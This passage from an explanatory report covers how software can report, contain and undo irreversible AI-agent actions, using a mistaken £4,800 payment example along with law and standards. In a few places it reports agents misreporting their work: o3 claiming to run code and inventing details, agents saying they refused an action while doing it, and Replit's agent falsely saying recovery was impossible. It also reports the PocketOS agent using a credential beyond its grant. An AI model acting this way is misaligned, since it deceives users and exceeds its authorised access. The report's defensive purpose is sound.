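Software could keep approval prompts for actions that have no good remedy and show fewer for the rest. It might let an agent make refundable bookings of up to £200 without asking, and notify the user after a reversible file edit. It can also hold irreversible actions until the end of a task, so the user approves one list of two payments and an email instead of answering three prompts. However, a long list brings back the original problem, as Sufi's batch approvals suggest.

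### What to report after a stop order

Instead of a single "cancelled", software can use five separate statuses and attach evidence and a time to each.

| Status | Evidence | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Stop requested | The software's record of the order | When the user pressed stop |
| Effect prevented | Removal from a queue before release, or a provider's final record that nothing happened | When the software removed the action, or when it checked |
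| Effect done | The provider's record, matched by idempotency key | When the effect happened |
| Compensated | A completed refund or published correction, with any residue | When the effect happened and when the remedy took place |
| Unknown | The request, and the result of the latest check | When the software last checked and when it will check again |

The user needs to know what happened to each action, as well as that a stop was requested. If an action was done and later compensated, the report should show both. A user who sees only "refunded" may not realise that the supplier had the money for three days or that the bank kept a fee. If the supplier has agreed to a refund but hasn't sent it, the status is still "done", with a note that a refund is due.

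The first check on the £4,800 payment came too early to find it, so the time of the check matters. It would be accurate to report "No payment found at 10:00:08, checking again", but false to report "no payment made".

### Keeping the agent's own account out of the status

Software should set these statuses from its own records and the provider's, following the ranking of evidence given earlier, and not from the model's text. Models can produce convincing accounts of things they have not done. In April 2025 Transluce, a research organisation, published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often reported that it had run code when it had no tool to do so. When testers questioned this, it sometimes invented details, such as a laptop it claimed to have used. Newer models may do this more or less often, but a user cannot tell from the text alone whether an account is true.

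The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Mind the GAP*, a 2026 paper by Cartagena and Teixeira that Waghmare and Sufi cite, covers cases where an agent's text and its tool calls diverge. The agent may refuse an action in its text but carry it out anyway, so a user who read only the conversation would believe that nothing had happened. Replit's agent made a different kind of false statement when it told its user that recovery was impossible.

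The model can still explain a status in plain language or answer questions about it, but the software should display the status in a separate part of the screen that the model cannot write to. If the model writes "I've cancelled the payment" while the status shows "unknown", the user can at least see that the two conflict.

### The notice in the example

The user at the small firm pressed stop at 10:00:06. Many programs would now display something like this:

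> Cancelled.

That is true of the email but wrong about the payment. It also leaves out that the notice was public for seven seconds. A user might believe it, correct the invoice and pay the supplier a second time.

At 10:00:10 the software could display this instead:

> The agent has stopped. Two of its three actions need your attention. We don't yet know whether the £4,800 payment went through. The agent sent it at 10:00:03, but the bank showed no payment at 10:00:08 and has not confirmed it. We are still checking and expect an answer by 10:01:03. We ask you not to pay this invoice again until then. The public notice was published at 10:00:02 and removed at 10:00:09, so other people may have seen or copied it. We deleted the email to the client at 10:00:06, before it was sent.

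The notice puts the payment first because the user could make that problem worse in the next minute. It doesn't mention the crawler that copied the page, since the agent's software has no record of it, but it doesn't suggest that there were no copies either. At 10:00:28, when the bank returns the matching record, the software should update the payment:

> The bank credited the supplier with £4,800 at 10:00:07, so your stop order came too late. You can ask the supplier for a refund.

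The software should send this update, for instance by email or phone notification, even if the user has closed the window. Otherwise the last status the user sees will be "unknown".

### Brief or full notices

The notice at 10:00:10 is about 90 words long, and somebody who has just pressed stop is probably in a hurry. People can miss the one sentence that matters in a long notice, and if every stop order produces a page of times and references, they will learn to close it without reading it. This is the main argument for a short notice, and research on medical and browser warnings gives it some support.

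But a brief notice is safe only if it is accurate when read alone. "Cancelled" fails that test, and so does "Stopped", which a user could take to mean that the actions had stopped as well as the agent. This version would fit on a phone's lock screen:

> Agent stopped. Payment unconfirmed: don't pay again yet. Notice was public for 7 seconds. Email not sent.

It leaves out the evidence, which the user could open with a tap. Most people will never need the bank's reference or the time of each check, but whoever has to trace the payment or answer a complaint will. The software should therefore store the full version.

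If the software had forty of the agent's actions to report, one line for each would be too much. It could instead give a count of the actions it had prevented and list only those that were done or whose outcome was unknown, starting with any that the user could still make worse. The list should include every action with an unknown outcome, even though these are the most awkward to explain.

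## Containing further consequences and following a recovery path

At 10:00:28 the user at the small firm learns that the supplier has the £4,800. The user already knows that outsiders may have copied the notice. The supplier may still start work on the order, and the wrong notice may spread to other websites. Containment means stopping an effect from causing further effects like these. It begins before any repair, because a refund can take days and a supplier may act on a payment within minutes.

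### The order of containment

1. Stop new actions. The program that carries out the agent's tool calls refuses every call that would change something.
2. Withdraw the agent's credentials, in case it can reach a service without going through that program.
3. Halt any automations that the effect has triggered.
4. Preserve the records of what happened.
5. Warn the people who may act on the effect.

The first two steps take seconds and need little outside help. The second guards against what happened at PocketOS, where the agent used a token from an unrelated file. The firm therefore has to revoke every credential the agent could read, as well as those it gave the agent.

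A complete freeze can do harm by blocking repairs. Taking the notice down at 10:00:09 was a change to the website, so a block on all changes would have prevented it. A separate repair program, with its own credentials and a short list of permitted actions, avoids this problem.

The third step depends on knowing what an effect sets off. When a payment goes out, the firm's accounting program may mark the invoice as paid and confirm a delivery date. When a notice is published, another program may post it on social media. The firm can pause its own programs but not the supplier's, and agent software rarely records which effects triggered which. In most of the systems that *Always-On Agents* surveyed, there is no bounded set of decisions to repair after an agent has acted on a bad record. Benchmarks give developers little reason to change this. AppWorld and τ-bench check whether an agent's action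 was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

Preserving records comes fourth, but the software should write them from the start, to storage the agent cannot change. Killing a program discards whatever it held only in memory, and MJ Rathbun's operator decided to delete the machine the agent had run on.

A warning should tell people what to do. "We paid the wrong invoice, so please don't start work yet" is more useful to a supplier than "we are investigating an incident". A warning is also an external action that nobody can recall, so a person should approve it, or at least approve its wording in advance.

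### Why a withdrawn token may keep working

Many services use self-contained access tokens. The token lists what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and the issuer signs it. When a request arrives, the service checks the signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service cannot detect that the user has withdrawn the token. If the agent received a one-hour token at 09:30 and the user withdraws it at 10:00:06, the service will keep accepting it until 10:30.

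An agent often also holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. OAuth, the usual standard for this kind of access, added a way to revoke tokens in 2013. A service that offers revocation must support it for refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends it for access tokens. A stop button may therefore prevent renewal but leave the agent with access until its current access token expires.

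Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay before a withdrawal takes effect. With a five-minute token, the agent loses access within five minutes, but it has to renew 12 times an hour and cannot work if the issuer is down. The service can instead check the token with the issuer at every request, so a withdrawal takes effect at the next request, but this adds a message to each call. A firm might reasonably accept that for payments and use longer-lived tokens for reading a calendar.

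Neither method affects a request that the service has already accepted, such as the £4,800 payment.

### Leases and fencing numbers

A lease is a permission that ends at a fixed time unless the holder renews it. Once it expires, the resource's owner can give the permission to another program without hearing from the previous holder. Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. Nelson's expiration remedy for orphaned calls works in much the same way.

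The first program may have frozen, however, and may not notice that its lease has ended. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, described the usual protection in 2016. Each new lease comes with a higher number, called a fencing token, which the holder attaches to its requests. The service remembers the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower. Suppose an agent is editing a price list on the firm's website:

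| Time | Event | Highest number at the web server |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent gets a 30-second lease with the number 33 and saves new prices | 33 |
| 14:00:20 | The agent's software checks the lease and prepares a second change, but its computer freezes | 33 |
| 14:00:30 | The lease expires | 33 |
| 14:00:35 | A repair program gets a lease with the number 34 and puts the correct prices back | 34 |
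| 14:00:50 | The agent's computer recovers and sends the second change with the number 33. The server rejects it | 34 |

Without the numbers, the late change would have overwritten the correct prices. The protection starts only when the server receives a higher number. If the repair program had waited until 14:01 to make its change, the server would have accepted the agent's request at 14:00:50. After a stop order, the software should therefore send a higher number to every service immediately, even if it has nothing to repair yet.

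The service has to compare the numbers, so a firm can use them on its own servers but generally not with a bank or mail provider. An expiry time on a payment request does a similar job if the bank enforces it.

### Exposed credentials

Some publications are irreversible but do little harm if the publisher acts quickly. Suppose an agent writes a public help page with an example that contains the key to the firm's customer database. Programmers call such a key a secret, which McDaniel defines as any plain text that grants access when used, in the SE Radio podcast interview *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026).

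Deleting the page does not solve the problem. Automated programs search public pages and code for keys, often within minutes, and code-sharing sites keep earlier versions of a file. The firm cannot take the key back from someone who has copied it, but it can make its database refuse the key:

1. Create a new key, with no more access than the firm's programs need.
2. Give it to the programs that used the old one.
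3. Disable the old key and test that the database rejects it.
4. Search the database's logs for any use of the old key since publication.
5. Remove any accounts, keys or sessions that a stranger created with it.

If the logs show that a stranger is already using the key, the firm should disable it first. The firm's own programs will stop working until they have the new key, but waiting would give the stranger more time to copy customers' records. The last step, cutting off any access obtained with the old key, is easy to forget. On Amazon's cloud service, for example, someone with a stolen key can obtain temporary credentials that may keep working after the owner disables the key.

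Replacing the key works because it is useful only while the database accepts it. A patient cannot replace a disclosed medical history in the same way. If a stranger used the key to copy customer records before the firm disabled it, the firm cannot recall those copies either.

Many owners leave leaked keys valid for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of the secrets that were valid in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026. The figures for secrets from 2023, 2024 and 2025 are 66%, 70% and 77%. The previous year's edition gave 70% for 2022, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*. If both editions counted in the same way, owners revoked only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets between the two editions.

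GitGuardian sells software for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The figures also presumably cover only secrets that it could test, and about 46% of critical secrets have no vendor-provided way to test them. GitGuardian's explanation is still plausible. It says secrets most often stay unrevoked because security teams lack the governance needed to handle them in a repeatable way. Replacing a key can also break a working system.

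### The states of a recovery path

A recovery path is a repeatable procedure that a firm fixes in advance for an action that nobody stopped in time. It consists of states, each with an owner, a deadline, a list of permitted actions and an exit test. A path for a mistaken payment might look like this:

| State | Owner | Deadline | Permitted actions | Exit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | The agent's software | 10 seconds for the block, token expiry for the rest | Block calls, withdraw credentials, save records, send approved warnings | A test call with the agent's credentials fails |
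| Establish | The software, then the bookkeeper | Time *T*, then one working day | Read-only queries | The bank's final record, or "not found" after *T* |
| Decide | Bookkeeper | The same day | Choose a remedy within a spending limit | A written decision |
| Repair | Bookkeeper | Ten working days | The chosen remedy and nothing else | The agreed sum is in the firm's account |
| Escalate | Managing director | Five working days | Choose another remedy, take legal advice or accept the loss | A new decision |
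| Closed | Managing director | None | Reopen the case | Every effect has a final status, and its residue is on file |

A case that misses its deadline moves to "escalate". Without this rule, it could stay in "repair" for months if the supplier did not answer. The exit test should describe a result rather than an attempt. "Refund requested" would be a poor test because the firm could close the case without getting any money.

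*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that modify themselves, argues that a rollback should be a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction to restore an old prompt. Besides the prompt, the developer may need the old settings, the tool versions and a way to convert the agent's stored memory. For changes to outside systems, the paper adds compensating transactions and an incident process. A firm could rehearse recovering a payment by sending a supplier £1 and getting it back. A rehearsal might also have helped Railway, which for more than 30 hours could not tell Crane whether it could recover PocketOS's data.

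### Choosing a remedy

Restoration is the best remedy when possible, but the firm must first check whether restoring a saved copy would erase later edits. Compensation suits an effect that another action can offset at a known cost, such as a booking that can be cancelled for a fee. People who now have false information need a correction, even if the firm has returned money or deleted a page.

Sometimes it is best to accept the loss. If a remedy costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and recovers *V*, it is worth trying on financial grounds when *pV* is greater than *c*. Spending £30 of staff time on a 90% chance of recovering £4,800 is clearly worthwhile, since 0.9 × £4,800 is £4,320, but spending it to recover a £12 fee is not. This calculation works only for losses that fall on the firm, because a manager cannot accept a loss such as the disclosure of a customer's medical history on the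 customer's behalf.

Compensation can fail, but some definitions of rollback barely account for this. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning the agent to a checkpoint and compensating for every operation that has already committed. It gives the output as the restored state *σ*₀, after running the compensating actions "if available". If a compensating action is missing or fails, the agent's own state may be back at *σ*₀ but the outside world is not, and the restored agent may have no record of the difference.

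The software should treat a remedy as a new external action, with its own idempotency key, status and limit on retries. When the retries run out, it should pass the case to a person, with a list of everything it has tried. A correction can make matters worse. For example, if 500 people receive an email explaining that a named customer doesn't owe money, most of them may be hearing the rumour for the first time.

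### Whether the agent should do the repair

Vanlightly doubted that an agent with an inaccurate context should repair its own mistake. Some newer systems let the same agent continue but change its context first. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment to an earlier checkpoint, then gives the agent information from the failed attempts so it can try something else. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback when, for example, its recent actions repeat without progress. The tool it uses to make the request accepts only a reason and cannot itself modify the environment.

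Separating the request from the repair makes sense for external actions too. The agent that made the mistake has the details of the task and can start immediately, but the cause of the mistake may still be present. If a malicious instruction on a web page led to the payment, that instruction may still be in its context. Containment has also withdrawn the agent's credentials, and returning them for the repair would undo that containment. A new agent would start with a clean context, but it would know less about the task and might make the same error if it used the same model.

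The original agent can still list its actions and draft a refund request. An ordinary program can carry out remedies that follow a tested procedure, such as cancelling a refundable booking, and a person should approve any others. Evidence that a remedy worked should come from the bank or other service, not the agent, whoever carries it out.

### Recovering the payment and correcting the notice

Suppose the small firm had moved its open day from 12 to 19 June, but the agent worked from the old plan. The notice and the email gave the wrong date. The payment went to a marquee company for a £4,800 invoice that the company had already replaced with one for £4,200.

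| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 June, 10:00:06 | The software blocks new actions and withdraws the agent's bank token, which the bank will accept until 10:30 |
| 10:00:28 | The bank's record confirms the payment. The software passes the case to the bookkeeper |
| 10:20 | The marquee company sees the payment and books a driver for 12 June |
| 10:30 | The bookkeeper phones the company, which cancels the driver at a cost of £60 |
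| 10:45 | The firm publishes a corrected notice at the original address |
| Tuesday 2 June | The company agrees to keep £4,200 for the correct invoice and £60 for the driver, and to return £540 |
| Wednesday 3 June | An events website corrects the date that it had copied from the first notice |
| Friday 5 June | The £540 reaches the firm's account |
| Friday 12 June | The wrong date passes, and the firm closes the case |

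The bank could not cancel the payment, because an instant payment is normally final once the money arrives. The firm could have asked for all £4,800 back and then paid the new invoice, but putting part of the money towards that invoice saved a transfer. The three amounts add up to £4,800, so the bookkeeper can account for it all. An approved warning sent at 10:00:28 would have reached the company about 20 minutes before it booked the driver, and might have saved the £60.

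The website's log showed one request during the seven seconds, from a crawler that collects dates for an events website. The agent's software had no record of the crawler. The firm asked the events website to correct its entry instead of deleting it, since people who had seen the wrong date needed the right one. The new notice reads: "Our open day is on 19 June. An earlier version of this notice gave the date as 12 June." The firm also put a sign on its door on 12 June, because it could not contact everyone who had read the events website.

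| Action | Final status | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Done on 1 June at 10:00:07, compensated on 5 June | A £60 charge, and four days without the £540 |
| Notice | Done on 1 June at 10:00:02, corrected by 3 June | An unknown number of people read the wrong date, and two came on 12 June |
| Email | Prevented on 1 June at 10:00:06 | None |

The bookkeeper files this table with the logs, the bank's record and the company's written agreement, so the auditor can later see why the company received £4,800 for a £4,200 invoice.

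### European rules on stopping and reporting

Most of this recovery path is voluntary. The "stop" button in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and would not normally cover an agent that pays a firm's invoices. Article 14 also requires the system to come to a halt "in a safe state", which the Act does not define. If an agent has bought a nonrefundable ticket but not yet recorded it, finishing the record might be safer than stopping immediately.

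The rule does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as machinery.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a mistaken £4,800 payment would not qualify. According to the law firm Jones Walker, providers have between two and 15 days to report, depending on the incident. Until they have told the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This supports preserving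 records before starting repairs.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027 because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) includes a draft form that providers can use to prepare.

### American law on mistakes in automated transactions

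The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by 49 US states, gives people a limited right to avoid the effects of a mistake. Section 10, which the West Virginia Legislature, for example, enacted as *Effect of change or error*, covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's "electronic agent", a term broad enough to include an ordinary online shop. Suppose a customer types 100 chairs instead of 10, and the shop's software gives no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer can avoid the order if they promptly notify the shop, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the chairs and have not benefited from them.

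A confirmation screen usually defeats this right because it gives the customer a chance to correct the error. Only individuals have the right, so the small firm could not use it. The outcome is less clear when a customer's own AI agent orders 100 chairs, because the section refers to an error "made by the individual" and a shop could argue that the customer made none.

Businesses can use another part of the section, which also appears in the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in transmission and only one follows it, that party may avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. For example, a buyer and a supplier could agree that the supplier's software will repeat every quantity back to the buyer before accepting an order. This would catch a number that changed in transmission, but not one that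 the buyer's agent chose wrongly.

### Official guidance on incidents and rollback

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used guide to computer security incidents, SP 800-61. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services describes it as a proven four-phase cycle in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for an event on AI incidents. The phases are preparation, detection and analysis, containment with eradication and recovery, and a review afterwards. NIST reorganised the guide in 2025, but many firms' plans still follow those phases.

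The guide assumes a security breach, but an agent can do damage with permission the firm gave it, as in the open-day example, where there is no intruder to remove. Wallsten reports in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST the guide does not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

They were answering NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026). NIST asked how far anyone had implemented "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of agents' unwanted actions, and listed this among the nine questions that respondents with little time should answer first. According to Wallsten, monitoring with rollback was among the most frequent requests in the replies. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that existing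 security principles remain relevant but need adapting to agents. Neither NIST's request nor the responses to it oblige a firm to offer a rollback.

The current version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the media and technology regulator IMDA, gives more specific advice. The first version dates from 22 January 2026, according to a ministry announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments and messages, and a way to take a faulty agent offline. If the approval system itself fails, the software should refuse the action. Serious alerts should halt the agent until a person has reviewed them, and a catastrophic fault may call for termination and a fallback. Nobody should be able to delete the records of a failure.

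The framework gives the example of Dayos, a company that sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. An agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%. Dayos counts everything in the first group as fully reversible, including requests for access. This seems too generous, because an employee will still know what they read after the company withdraws access. Waghmare and Sufi also put changes to access rights in their second most severe class.

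### A general system for reversing agents' actions

Firms now have to arrange reversals separately with each bank, shop or website. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose "rollback infrastructure", shared mechanisms for voiding or undoing agents' actions and standard ways to request it. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies remove posts. Chan and colleagues want such functions to be easier to use, able to handle more requests and available in more places.

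Undoing an agent's actions has three proposed uses. A user could reverse the actions of an agent that malfunctioned or was hijacked. The operator of a messaging channel could contain malicious text spreading from agent to agent by removing it. Two parties could also agree to reverse a deal if an independent monitor found that one agent had manipulated the other. This might persuade people to accept deals with unfamiliar agents that they would otherwise refuse.

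The companies that would have to reverse transactions may resist, because unpredictable reversals make planning difficult and somebody has to examine each request. A shop that sells 100 lamps a week can plan for two returns a week, but if the number varies between two and 30, it cannot tell how many lamps to order. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene if the benefits outweigh these costs, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card charges.

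Easy reversals could also make people careless. If a firm can always get its money back, it has less reason to check what its agent pays, and whoever runs the reversal system bears part of the cost of its mistakes. Chan and colleagues propose insurance premiums or deductibles. With a 10% deductible, the firm would lose £480 on a mistaken payment of £4,800, which is probably enough to make it check. But a careful user would also have to pay the deductible if somebody hijacked their agent.

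They do not address how people might abuse the system. Some people who pay by card receive their goods and then dispute the charge, and a buyer could similarly blame an agent for a purchase they had wanted. An attacker might also send false reports to reverse a competitor's genuine payments. Requiring evidence of the original instruction, such as the signed record that Luitel proposes, would make both kinds of abuse harder. But an honest user whose agent kept poor records would then struggle to prove a real mistake.

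The recipient may also have relied on the action in good faith. Under English law since *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (House of Lords, 1991), a recipient who must return a mistaken payment can be excused to the extent that they changed their position because of it and repayment would be unfair. It is not obvious how an automatic reversal could take this into account. If the bank had simply taken the £4,800 back at 11:00, the marquee company would have been left with the £60 bill for the driver. The longer a reversal remains possible, the more such costs recipients are likely to have, unless they wait until a payment is final before acting on it.
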